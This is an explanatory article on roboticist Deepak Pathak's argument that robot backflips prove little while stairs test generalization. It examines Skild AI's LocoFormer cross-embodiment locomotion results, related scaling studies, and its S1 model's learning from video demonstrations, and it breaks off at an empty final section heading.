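# Deepak Pathak on generalization and narrow robot demonstrations

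## Why Pathak discounts robot backflips and points to stairs

Deepak Pathak is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief executive of Skild AI, a company that is building one model to control any robot. He argues that most videos of impressive robot feats show rehearsed or memorized behavior, and that a general robot brain has to be shown to work with bodies, tasks and places that are new to it. The best-known example of his argument is that a backflip is fairly easy for a robot while climbing stairs is hard, although most people would expect the opposite.

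Pathak grew up in a small town in India and earned a doctorate in AI at Berkeley, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*. He worked at Meta's AI laboratory before founding Skild in 2023 with Abhinav Gupta, a Carnegie Mellon colleague. Investors valued the company at $1.5 billion in 2024 and at $14 billion by August 2026, according to Tutova (2026) in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*. Skild offers one model for every robot, so it stands to gain if customers come to believe that a polished demonstration on one robot means little. So do its backers, some of whom make the same argument in public. This is a good reason to judge Skild's own videos by the standard Pathak applies to other companies' videos.

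### How a robot learns a movement

A policy is a trained program that takes in a robot's joint angles, the tilt of its body and sometimes camera images, and sends commands to its motors many times a second. Engineers once wrote such programs by hand, but now they mostly train them, and much of the training happens in a physics simulation of the robot and its surroundings. TheWrap's 2024 interview *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn't LLMs* describes how Pathak gives a simulated robot a goal, lets it fail until it reaches the goal, and then moves the policy into a physical machine. Figure AI, a humanoid maker, told Popular Science in *Fancy humanoid robot no longer walks like it urgently needs a toilet* that it can generate years' worth of data in days through simulation.

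A policy learns whatever earns a good score in training. Suppose every simulated step is 17 centimeters high. The policy may learn to lift each foot 18 centimeters, score perfectly, and then trip on a 20-centimeter step. This is called overfitting, which means learning a solution that fits the training conditions but fails when they change. Generalization means performing well in conditions that differ from those in training. The strictest way to check for it is a zero-shot test, which uses something new that the policy has never practiced.

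Fine-tuning, or post-training, is further training of a general model on data from one task or site. Skild does this too. *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025), a post by its team, describes a model that learns first from simulation and internet video, then from targeted real-world data for each customer. Fine-tuning is a sensible way to make a robot work in a particular factory, but the robot's success afterward is mostly evidence of how well it works in that factory.

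### Moravec's paradox and Pathak's version of it

Pathak frames his argument with an observation by Hans Moravec, an earlier Carnegie Mellon roboticist. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *The Universal Robot*, which he wrote a few years later, describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford in the early 1970s attached cameras and arms to programs that reasoned about as well as college freshmen. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Moravec attributed the gap to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but abstract reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand. He said people overlook the older skills because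 everyone has them.

Pathak said in a July 2025 press release from Skild AI that in robotics "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard." He said many current models concentrate on dancing and kung fu "because they are free-space actions and do not require any generalization." In free-space actions, the robot touches nothing but the ground. He contrasted these with climbing stairs under adversarial conditions and assembling small parts, which "require vision and reasoning about contact dynamics."

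Moravec's 1988 comparison was between thinking and moving, so it would class a backflip as hard. Pathak divides movement itself into the kind a robot can do without vision and the kind it can't. Moravec probably would not have objected. He listed stairs and rough terrain among the things the first useful general robots would have to manage, and he complained that each new fashion in AI "produces some simple showcase demonstrations, then bogs down on real problems."

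### A backflip and a staircase, step by step

A simulator can reproduce nearly everything about a robot's backflip. The engineers know the robot's mass, the lengths of its limbs and the strength of its motors. The floor is flat, and the robot starts from the same stance each time. Once it leaves the ground, gravity and the speed of the jump fix the path of its center of mass, and the policy controls only how the limbs fold and when they open for the landing. Nothing else in the scene moves or pushes on the robot. The policy can therefore practice one flip an enormous number of times in simulation, and the flip on camera is close to being one more repetition. Lichtenberg calls the backflip a physics problem that computers have handled well for decades.

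Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026) describes such a rehearsal. To dispose of its old humanoids, the company taught them to jump into molten steel. The team used stunt artists' movements as a reference, trained a new model in simulation, and practiced second-floor drops onto airbags in San Jose. The real jumps took place at a Finnish foundry that the team had never visited, but they could work out most of what the jump depended on beforehand.

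On a staircase, the robot has to put each foot where the step actually is. If a foot is a few centimeters too low, it catches the edge, and if it lands short, the heel hangs off. Each landing also shifts the body, so the next stride starts from a slightly different stance than planned, and small errors build up unless the robot corrects them. It has to see or feel the next step and adjust while the leg is still moving.

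Pathak made this point at a conference in December 2025, as Gordon reported in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025). He showed a Skild robot skipping down a sidewalk and remarked that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything." But a person climbing stairs or picking up a bottle uses vision to "continuously correct" the movement. He called this interaction the root of human general intelligence and said it is unappreciated because almost everybody has it, which is nearly the same as Moravec's explanation. In the 2024 interview, he had already called the skill "sensory motor common sense" and illustrated it with a robot dog that adjusted to different angles and surfaces as it climbed outdoor stairs.

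Stella Yu, a University of Michigan computer scientist with no stake in Skild, agrees that vision was the missing capability. Yu, who trains simulated humanoids to hike, said in the university's *Simulated humanoid robots learn to hike rugged terrain autonomously* (2025) that humanoids had until then been mostly "blind," with human operators making their movement decisions.

But a robot can memorize three steps of known height on a stage as easily as a flip. Stairs test generalization only when the steps vary and the policy has not practiced on those particular ones, and a video rarely shows whether both are true.

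### What a video leaves out

In an unsigned post, *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), the Skild team argues that companies film their robots in clean, controlled conditions, creating an "illusion of competence" that breaks when something unexpected happens. The team blames overfitting to a single machine. Most walking controllers, it says, learn on one robot and memorize a solution that is useless once a motor jams or a leg breaks. Skild instead trained one model on 100,000 simulated robots. A month earlier, Gupta had said that a model that works on only one piece of hardware "will never generalize."

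Skild's investors describe a somewhat different fault. In the July 2025 press release, Raviraj Jain of Lightspeed called many rival demonstrations "overfitted for the specific demo environment." A policy that keeps a robot walking with a locked knee could still get it stuck in an unfamiliar kitchen. Stephanie Zhan of Sequoia, who shared the stage with Pathak in December 2025, said that viral videos don't show how the makers trained the robot or whether it can work in an uncontrolled setting. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the rival laboratory Physical Intelligence, takes a similar view of staged demonstrations.

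A viewer who sees a humanoid climb one flight of stairs cannot tell whether it trained on thousands of simulated staircases or only on that one. The viewer also cannot tell how many attempts failed or what the makers changed between takes, if anything. A robot that succeeds nine times in ten and one that succeeds once in forty can both produce a single good take. Sometimes it is also unclear whether a person was controlling the robot. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* notes that Tesla apparently hired people to operate its humanoids remotely. When Figure released a video of its robot climbing a ladder in August 2026, Humanoid.guide's *Figure 03 demonstrates autonomous ladder climbing in video* asked for repeated runs, ladders of varied geometry and full disclosure of the conditions.

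Some companies do publish such figures. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence filmed its robots doing chores such as opening a door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. It also reported that the policies, fine-tuned on less than nine hours of data for most tasks, succeeded 52% of the time on average, which few people would guess from the films.

### Who else has shown stairs

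In August 2025, Pathak asked a writer for the Association for Advancing Automation, "Have you seen any of these famous humanoid companies showing stairs?" The writer, whose article is *Skild's Brain Helps Injured Robots Learn To Limp*, vaguely remembered one company doing so. Pathak replied that such videos had largely been short clips from controlled laboratories. Skild had just released a compilation of a humanoid, made by the Chinese company Unitree and running Skild's model, going up and down stairs of many sizes outside the lab. In one scene someone pulls the robot back sharply with a rope, and in another it steps onto and off a wheeled platform truck. It occasionally stumbles and recovers. The range of stairs makes this better evidence than a single flight would be, though Skild chose the clips.

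The challenge was a little unfair even then. By May 2024 the Chinese firm LimX Dynamics had shown its CL-1 humanoid climbing stairs with real-time perception of the terrain, and moving around both indoors and outdoors, as OODA Loop reported. Since then the examples have multiplied, with very uneven evidence behind them:

- Figure says that its Figure 03 manages stairs on its own, a company claim that The Decoder relayed in *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes*.
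- LimX's Oli ran up a 33-step spiral staircase in 12 seconds, according to the journal paper *FastStair* (2026). That is nearly three steps a second, with every step rising the same 17 centimeters.
- PNDbotics included stair climbing in its booth at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, as Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) records. The public could watch, but the company had set the stage.
- AGIBOT's A3 goes up and down stairs in a clip from November 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese-made humanoid robot moves up and down stairs with ease* (2026). Twelve days later Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) showed the A3 Ultra climbing stairs and squeezing sideways through gaps. Each clip comes with only a caption.

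The best evidence comes from an event that no robot company staged. On November 2, 2026, nearly 90 teams brought robots to Mount Tai in eastern China, where the main course climbs more than 3,100 stone steps over 3.9 kilometers. The steps are centuries old and vary in height and width, and some are barely deep enough for half an adult foot. Zhang (2026), in *Robots tackle Mount Taishan in climbing competition, showcasing powerful capabilities*, reports that the E1 humanoid from Shandong Yobotics came second in the humanoid race in 36 minutes 18 seconds. That time deserves some caution because it beats the winning robot dog's by more than seven minutes, which suggests that the humanoids may have run a shorter course, and because Zhang does not mention how much people helped the E1. People's Daily Online's *On Mount Tai, a tough test for China's robots* (2026) describes failures that a promotional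 video would have left out. Several humanoids lost their balance, some fell shortly after setting off, and others depended heavily on human operators.

So other companies have answered Pathak's challenge, at least one of them on irregular outdoor steps, and he can no longer use stairs to set Skild apart. The falls still support his claim about difficulty. About ten weeks before the climb, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor ran 100 meters in 9.32 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde fulgurant boucle le 100 mètres en 9,32 secondes* (2026). The comparison is loose because these were different machines, but it fits what Pathak would predict.

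### Where the argument is weak

Pathak's claim that free-space motions "do not require any generalization" is too strong. A simulator never quite matches the real floor or motors, and a policy has to handle the difference even to walk. Figure prepared its humanoid for ordinary walking by exposing simulated copies to varied terrain, trips and shoves. Skild's own work is also evidence against the claim. The robots in its September 2025 post mostly just walk, touching only the ground, and Skild presents them as proof of adaptation because they do so with broken legs or jammed wheels. A robot on a staircase also touches only the ground, if steps count as ground. Stairs are harder because the robot does not know the shape of the ground in advance.

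A weaker version of Pathak's argument still holds. A robot can perform a backflip or a dance without generalizing, so a video of one is poor evidence that it generalizes. Understanding AI, which is outside the industry, similarly concludes that dancing robots reveal little about useful work, because most physical labor involves handling objects, which is much harder to train.

Moravec's paradox is weaker support. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would plot a broad sample of tasks by their difficulty for people and for machines. Narayanan argued that researchers instead remember the interesting cases and ignore the countless tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices, which makes the relationship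 look inverse. Another essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes the same objection. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, states the paradox more modestly, saying that a task's difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for AI.

Pathak can dismiss backflips if the difficulty of a task for people correlates only weakly with its difficulty for robots, because a feat that is hard for people then says little about how capable the robot is. The weak correlation does not show that stairs will stay hard for robots. Computer vision was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox, Narayanan notes, until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012. Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to the web having so little data on physical skills. If that is right, climbing stairs may be among the first everyday tasks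 robots master, because a simulator can generate thousands of staircases of any size, while peanut butter is harder to simulate.

Some of Skild's athletic videos meet Pathak's standard better than others. The skipping robot fails it, as he said when he showed it. *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes how Skild trained its soccer players. A policy built on S1, Skild's main model, played soccer in simulation against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Scoring was the only objective, but the policy learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle without separate rewards for those skills. After 140 simulated years, the team moved the policy into a real humanoid and challenged it to a match.

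That account leaves out the drills described in Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), where the model first learned to dribble and kick. Each drill had its own reward and a human reference to follow. The basic feat was not new, since Google DeepMind had transferred one-on-one soccer from simulation to miniature humanoids by 2024.

Soccer involves more than free-space motion. The robot has to deal with a ball and with an opponent who keeps changing the problem, and a human opponent does things that no simulated copy did. Yet 140 years of practice, or about 1.2 million hours, is still extensive rehearsal of one game. In its post, Skild doesn't report the number of real matches, the scores, the number of falls, or any trial with a different robot or an altered pitch. Narayanan had used soccer as his example of something easy for people and still hard for AI. Skild's film shows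 that a humanoid can now play, but not how well it would play anywhere else.

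## Robots the model has never controlled

To counter memorization, Skild trains one policy on so many different robots that no single way of walking works for all of them. If the robots include short legs, long legs and wheels, for example, the policy must identify the kind of body it is controlling and move accordingly to score well. Skild then tests the policy on a robot that was not in the training set.

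In September 2025, Skild AI reported testing a model on physical robots it had never controlled, after training it on 100,000 simulated ones. Roboticists call a robot's particular body, including its limbs, joints, motors and sensors, an embodiment. The team called its model "omni-bodied" to distinguish it from "cross-embodied" models, which control only a few bodies.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) gives the technical details. All three authors worked at Skild. The paper reports the same number of training robots as the post and many of the same tests, some in nearly the same words, so the two almost certainly describe the same model.

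GenLoco, a controller that predates LocoFormer, learned from many variants of a four-legged robot and then worked on real ones, according to *PolyMorph* (2026), a later paper on the same problem. LocoFormer adds two-legged and wheeled robots, far more computing and a much longer memory.

### How the training works

A program generates the training robots in four families: bipeds, quadrupeds, and wheeled versions of each. It follows the usual design conventions for legged robots but does not copy any robot on the market. It varies the joints and their order, the mass and where it sits, how strongly the motors respond, and how far each joint can bend. Engineers often randomize a simulator's physics a little to allow for the simulator's errors. Liu and colleagues randomized the physics far more, so that a policy had to adapt to do well.

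These robots have different numbers of motors, so the policy works from one master list of joints that is long enough for most current legged robots. It outputs a target position for every joint on the list, and each robot uses the entries that apply to it. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a 2026 post about a later model, says of LocoFormer that "the policy is never told which body it is driving." That is true of the robot's weight and leg length, but someone has to match the robot's motors to the list beforehand, and the unused entries presumably reveal something about the body.

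The policy has to discover the rest by moving. If it swings a leg forward and the body tips further than it would on most robots, the leg is probably heavy or long, and the next step should allow for that. Adapting to recent experience held in the model's input, without changing its weights, is called in-context learning. Most walking controllers keep only a few hundred milliseconds of experience, which may be enough to handle small differences in one familiar robot but is too little to identify an unknown one.

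Liu and colleagues also changed what the policy earns reward for. In ordinary training, a fall ends the attempt, and the policy starts the next one with no memory of it. Here, the policy makes several attempts, or trials, with the same robot and keeps its memory throughout. It learns to maximize the total reward over all of them:

J = E[ Σᵢ Σₜ γ^(t + Hᵢ₋₁) · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

R is the reward for taking action a when the robot is in state s. The inner sum adds up the time steps of one trial, and the outer sum adds up the trials. Hᵢ₋₁ is the number of steps that earlier trials used, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over randomly generated robots. Since every trial counts toward the same total, a clumsy first attempt can raise the total if the policy learns something from it that keeps the robot upright in the next. Liu and colleagues gave each robot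 a random amount of practice time before a final trial, and made both the practice and the trials longer as training went on.

This helps only if the policy can remember the earlier attempts. LocoFormer uses a Transformer-XL, a network that splits its history into segments and lets each layer look back one segment further than the layer below. With six layers and 128-step segments, the policy can use information from the current segment and the six before it, a total of 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second. On a real robot, the policy has direct access to only the latest 255 steps, about five seconds, and older information reaches it indirectly through the layers.

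Training the model took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot. Spread over 100,000 robots, that is one two-hundredth of the usual amount for each.

### Ten unseen robots in simulation

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated copies of ten real robots that were not in the training set: five bipeds, three quadrupeds and two robots with wheels. Each robot had to head for a random goal in 1,000 simulated environments with rough ground and heavily randomized physics. A score of 1 means the robot covered the whole distance. LocoFormer performed worst on TRON1, a LimX Dynamics biped without ankle joints.

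| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Policy given the robot's body plan, with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

LocoFormer came close to the specialists without training on any of these robots. This is the best evidence in the paper because it rests on thousands of runs and compares LocoFormer with the alternatives. Practice made little difference on most of the robots, since LocoFormer already walked well on them, but it helped a lot on TRON1, which in simulation fell in its early trials and was walking steadily by the fourth.

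Training on varied robots is not enough by itself. A recurrent network, an older design that compresses its whole history into one running summary, trained in the same setting as LocoFormer and mostly failed.

The results for the policy that received the body plan are harder to interpret because it also had a shorter memory than LocoFormer, only 64 steps, or 1.3 seconds. It did slightly better than LocoFormer on one quadruped, the Unitree A1, and nearly as well on several other robots, but it failed almost completely on TRON1. Its low average suggests that a long memory matters, but doesn't show that knowing the body plan is useless. Liu and colleagues report no policy that had both a long memory and the body plan.

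They also doubled the range of the randomized physics and measured how long generated robots stayed up in six-second runs, with 50,000 runs for each amount of practice. Robots from all four families stayed up longer when the policy had more time to adapt.

### Sawn-off legs, a locked knee and stilts

The physical tests used four robots from one manufacturer, Unitree: the G1 and H1 humanoids, the four-legged Go2, and the Go2-W, which has wheels. The team also ran the two Go2 models upright on their hind legs. The most striking tests changed a robot's body:

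- The team cut off a robot's lower legs, which removed four joints. The robot stepped in place at first. Then it began to swing its thighs much further and moved off on the stumps. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the main text of the paper, but "tens of seconds" according to a figure caption.
- The team locked one of the Go2's knees in software while it was walking. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and walked again after 2 to 3 seconds.
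- The team disabled the Go2-W's wheels in software while it was rolling. It switched to walking, and went back to rolling when the wheels worked again. The paper gives no time for this.
- The team attached stilts that made the legs far longer, relative to the body, than any in training. The robot took a few unsteady steps and then walked normally. The paper gives no time for this either.

The clearest physical example of the policy learning from its own falls came from another test, in which the Go2 stood on its hind legs. These legs end in small knobs and have no ankle motors. The robot fell before the policy had time to identify the body. The policy kept the failed attempts in its memory, and on the third try the robot walked and stayed up when people pushed it.

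All of these are single filmed cases, including the comparison with an ordinary controller, which flipped the robot over when its legs were cut. Neither the post nor the paper reports how many times the team ran each test or how often the robot failed to recover. Most of the reported times are also approximate, as the two figures for the cut legs show.

Pathak and Gupta told the Association for Advancing Automation about one unplanned failure, in which one of their robots broke an ankle during a demonstration for important guests and limped to the end. An unplanned failure is a better test than a staged one, but this is an anecdote from the company's two founders.

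Skild's publicity went further than its research. Tangermann's *New AI Can Control a Robot Even If Its Legs Get Chainsawed* describes a video of a Skild engineer taking a chainsaw to a robot dog's legs, and quotes the company's claim to have built a brain "that nothing can stop." But according to the section on failure cases on the researchers' project page for *LocoFormer*, the policy may not adapt quickly enough when a difficult body changes suddenly, partly because a robot's body and physical properties stayed fixed throughout each training episode. If the robot falls as a result, the policy can use what it remembers to do better on the next try, though this is less useful outside a laboratory if the robot has just fallen down a staircase.

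### How new the unseen robots were

LocoFormer had never controlled the ten robots in the simulation test, but they were all bipeds, quadrupeds or wheeled robots, and it had trained on many thousands of robots from those families. Some of the ten departed from the training designs. The Berkeley Humanoid has two angled hip joints on each leg where the training bipeds had at most one, and the G1's joints are offset in a way that the program generating the training robots could not produce. LocoFormer scored 0.98 and 0.96 on these two robots, so it can handle at least small departures from the designs it trained on.

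A quadruped walking on three legs is much further from the training set, which had no three-legged robots. So are robots with sawn-off legs or stilts. LocoFormer has good statistics for robots that resemble its training robots, but only a handful of videos and no counts for these cases.

"Omni-bodied" is therefore more of a goal than a description. The experiment covered only locomotion, and it did not include six-legged robots, flying robots, or arms that handle objects. Liu and colleagues believe the method would work for other skills, but they acknowledge that people had to design the range of training robots by hand and that this may be hard to do in general. For walking, they could list most of what varies between robots, but it would be much harder to write a program that generates every kind of object and mess in a kitchen. They suggest that language models might eventually generate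 the training tasks.

### Whether more bodies help

Liu and colleagues varied the amount of computing and the number of layers, but they do not report a version with fewer robots. Their paper therefore can't show whether the policy needed 100,000 robots. Researchers outside Skild have tested this directly.

For *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a team from the University of California San Diego, the Technical University of Darmstadt and elsewhere generated 1,012 robots in three families (humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots). The team set aside a fifth of them for testing and trained policies on between 5% and 100% of the rest. Within a family, training on all the available robots instead of 5% could double the reward on unseen ones. Results for quadrupeds and six-legged robots stopped improving at around 100 training robots, while results for humanoids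 were still improving when all the training robots were used. Collecting more data from only 5% of the robots soon stopped helping.

These results support Skild's main idea, since varied training bodies helped in a way that extra practice on a few bodies did not. They also suggest that 100,000 robots may be more than a quadruped needs. But the simulated robots walked only on flat ground, and some properties that LocoFormer randomized, such as mass distribution, stayed fixed within each family.

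The team's best policy trained on 817 bodies, and it also worked on real Go2 and H1 robots without any training on them. The Go2 walked on grass, gravel and cobblestones, and it walked with a steady limp when the researchers restricted one of its knees. The H1 walked less well, and only on a flat laboratory floor. Unlike LocoFormer, this policy received a description of each robot's body.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, did a similar experiment with robot arms. They generated about a million arms and trained one policy to pick up objects, place them, and open and close things. It succeeded 63% of the time with new arms in new scenes. With half as many training arms, success fell by 6.5 percentage points, and with an eighth as many it fell by 26.8. Performance was thus still improving with more variety at 400,000 arms, far beyond the point where it leveled off for quadrupeds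 in the walking study.

Fan and colleagues also ran the policy on the OpenYAM, a real arm unlike nearly all of the training arms, and the policy completed 13 of 20 attempts. A comparison policy learned from the same simulated data but received no description of the arm's joints. It did almost as well in simulation, at 57.9%, and completed 11 of 20 attempts on a more typical real arm, but it failed all 20 on the OpenYAM. Fan and colleagues concluded that training on many robot bodies prepares a policy for robots that resemble them, while the description helps with a robot at the edge of that range.

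That is a reason to doubt that variety alone can produce a model for every body. LocoFormer doesn't need a detailed description of its body because it can learn about it by moving. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its base policy learns to walk using a full description of each robot, and a separate module learns to estimate that description from the robot's recent movements.

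### What Skild has shown on humanoids

Humanoids are the hardest case in these studies. *H-Zero* (2025), which also trains one policy on many humanoid bodies, uses it zero-shot on similar robots but briefly fine-tunes it for a new one. LocoFormer got the G1 and H1 humanoids to walk without fine-tuning. But in the damage tests where Liu and colleagues name the robot, it is always the four-legged Go2 or Go2-W.

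Pathak said in August 2026 that when a humanoid is moving, "its limbs can break and it can adapt on the fly." Wessling (2026) wrote in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* that these results came from an earlier version of the model, and that Skild had not yet had time to scale the new one, S1, to humanoids. Pathak still described Skild's model as able to work on anything from a quadruped to a humanoid or a fixed arm. S1 learns in context from a video of a person doing a task, and Skild's post about it reports results only for handling objects. None of the post's measurements compares S1's performance on robot bodies it was trained on with its performance on unfamiliar ones.

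About three weeks later, Skild had a soccer-playing policy built on S1 working on a humanoid, which Humanoids Daily identified as a Unitree G1. But Skild had trained that policy only for soccer, and it has not reported trying the policy on a damaged G1. The company also hasn't yet published full details of the training or of how it moved the policy from simulation to the robot.

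## Tasks the model was never trained on

Many of Skild's rivals build vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In July 2025, Skild AI complained that these companies start with a model trained on pictures and text, "sprinkle in less than 1% of real-world robot data" and call the result a robotics foundation model. It argued that such models recognize new objects but lack "true physical common sense." Knowing what a sponge looks like, for example, doesn't help much with wringing it out. Similarly, a VLA asked to put a toy dinosaur in a bowl may pick out the right toy because the web has many pictures of dinosaurs, but then grasp it the way it grasps everything else.

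General-purpose models have since weakened this complaint. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, called the results after five iterations "astonishingly good." Researchers at Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University then built RoboICL, which gives an unmodified Astra a few demonstrations and a running record of the robot's recent actions, according to 机器之心's *看一遍就会* (2026). The painting is a single demonstration by an employee of the company that made the model, so it proves little by Pathak's standard, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model without large amounts of robot data can only recognize things.

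### What a fine-tuned demonstration can hide

In its August 2026 post about S1, Skild AI extends the complaint to fine-tuning. It says a robust policy for even a moderately complex task takes tens to hundreds of hours of data from the conditions where the robot will work. With that much data, it adds, a policy trained from scratch can match the best performance of a fine-tuned foundation model. If so, the benefit of the general training is unclear.

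The post cites *FACTR 2* (2026), by Steven Oh, Pathak and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Waseda University, for this claim. The paper shows how well a narrow policy can perform, but it does not test a fine-tuned foundation model, so the claim that a narrow policy can match one is Skild's own. For each of five tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded 250 demonstrations on a pair of low-cost arms and trained policies to imitate them. The policies used an existing image encoder, but the part that chooses actions started from random weights. The tasks included joining LEGO blocks, fitting belts around pulleys and screwing on a cap. With the best settings, the policies completed roughly 77% to 93% of the stages, depending on the task.

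Pathak had named assembling small parts as one of the hard problems in robotics, but a policy can evidently learn much of it, for one set of parts, from 250 examples. Someone watching a robot fit a belt around two pulleys cannot tell whether the robot is running a general model or a policy trained only on those belts. Even a polished video of a fine-tuned model might look much the same if the model's general training had contributed nothing.

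The paper's results support Pathak better on free-space motion. Oh and colleagues estimated contact forces from the current in the arms' motors and divided each demonstration into free motion, the second before contact, and contact. On the belt task, the policy's predictions were worse just before and during contact than in free motion. When the team trained the policy more often on the second before contact, it completed 77% of that task's stages, up from 43%.

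### How S1 learns from a video

S1 is Skild's attempt to avoid fine-tuning. It extends LocoFormer's in-context learning from walking to handling objects. A person films a task once, the video goes into the model's prompt, and the robot attempts the task.

During training, S1 gets its only information about the task from a demonstration. The demonstration may be recorded in a different room, from a different camera angle or with a different body than the one the model has to control. Suppose the robot faces a table with a mug, a sponge and a plant. If every training example with those objects involved watering the plant, the model could predict the right movements without the demonstration. If other examples involve washing the mug or wiping the table, the model needs the demonstration to identify the task. LocoFormer's training relied on similar reasoning, but varied the robots instead of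 the tasks.

Skild trains its model on four kinds of data: teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely; videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint; simulation; and recordings from people wearing data-capture gloves. Teleoperation produces the most directly usable recordings but is slow. The videos are plentiful but show human hands. Skild says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends collecting data.

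Skild judges a task's difficulty by whether it was in the training data and how long it runs. The first matters because a model may need no demonstration for a task close to its training. The post quotes Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at NVIDIA, as saying that whether in-context learning works "depends on how far away the test is from training." Length matters because a short task of 5 to 25 seconds may be a single action, while in a long one the robot has to combine many actions, keep track of its progress and recover from mistakes.

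In the post's main examples, S1 potted a plant, cooked a pancake, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit. These tasks were hard because none was in the training data and they took up to ten minutes. According to the team's published timeline for the plant, recording started at 9:16 p.m., 22 minutes after the soil and pot arrived at the office, and the robot began working on its own at 9:27.

Flipping the pancake is the most interesting case because the movement itself was supposedly new, as well as the sequence it was part of. Pathak told Wessling that the team was "so paranoid" about the result that it searched all of its "millions of hours of data" for any kind of flipping and found none. He thinks the robot picked up the movement from how the spatula moved in the video.

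Skild was right to check its training data for pancake flips, but neither Pathak nor the post explains how the search worked. Nobody is likely to have watched millions of hours of recordings, so the team presumably searched labels or used software, and either could miss a flip. Generalist AI, a rival company, made a similar check after its robot used a dustpan in an unexpected way. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a search through the language descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes, and says only that, to the best of the team's knowledge, the training data contained no such use. Skild can't claim much more than that about the pancake flip. Parts of the movement, such as sliding a tool under something and turning the wrist, may well have been in the training data.

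### Video prompts against written instructions

Skild also ran a controlled comparison to measure how much the video helps. It trained one set of policies prompted with video and another set, the VLAs, prompted with language. Both sets used the same data, amount of compute and architecture, except for the part that reads the prompt. The training data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 hours. Skild tested the policies on two internal benchmarks, one with tasks from the training data and one with unseen tasks.

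| Test | Video prompt | Language prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks, 1,000 hours of data | 43% | 53% |
| Unseen tasks, 100,000 hours of data | 66% | 9% |
| Unseen tasks, after fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations | not fine-tuned | 66% |
| Unseen tasks, after fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations | not fine-tuned | 86% |

Language worked better on familiar tasks when data were scarce. Skild says this is because a model with few examples can overfit to the many details in a video. With more data, the video-prompted policy overtook the VLA on familiar tasks too, and it ended up far ahead on unseen ones.

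Skild trained the VLA itself, so the 9% doesn't measure any rival's model. Physical Intelligence, a rival, reports "early signs" of generalization in its π0.7 model, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. The two prompts also contain very different amounts of information. A video of someone potting a plant shows each step in order, while a short instruction leaves the robot to work out that it should dig a hole first. The post doesn't specify how detailed the written instructions were, or report a test in which the VLA received a separate instruction for each step. Some of the video's advantage may therefore come from showing the plan rather than how to move. This may not matter to a customer, because filming a task is easy, but it affects how strongly the result supports claims about the model's physical understanding.

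Skild fine-tuned the VLA on the unseen tasks with up to 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations, and estimated by interpolation that the VLA needed about 380 to match one video. If each demonstration took five minutes, 380 would take about 32 hours. But fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations beat the single video by 20 percentage points, so a factory that needs one job done reliably still has good reason to fine-tune. Skild expects the gap to shrink with more pre-training. In September 2026, it also presented self-play, the method behind its soccer player, as a further training stage after S1.

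### Moving the objects

A task can also be familiar while the scene is not. To test this, Skild defined five levels of change:

- Level 1: the same objects in the same places.
- Level 2: objects shifted by 15 centimeters and 30 degrees.
- Level 3: objects shifted by 30 centimeters and 45 degrees.
- Level 4: different objects with the same uses, plus height changes of about 15 centimeters.
- Level 5: a layout that forces the robot to do half of the actions with the opposite arm.

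In one experiment, the team moved the scene of a known task with narrow training data steadily further from the training conditions. The VLA handled small shifts, but at level 5 its performance fell by up to three times as much as the video-prompted policy's. The video may have supplied the plan here too, since Skild notes that a user can prompt the model with a video that suits the new layout.

A second experiment kept the training conditions fixed and increased the difference between the scene and the video. The video-prompted policy handled moved and substituted objects, but its success dropped significantly at level 5, where the video showed the wrong arm doing the work. Skild says S1 treats a demonstration as "a specification of the goal" and not as a path to copy. In one of its examples, the video showed a watering can but the robot had only a cup of water, and S1 watered the plant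 with the cup. However, the level 5 result suggests that the model still depends a good deal on how the person did the task.

### What 66% measures

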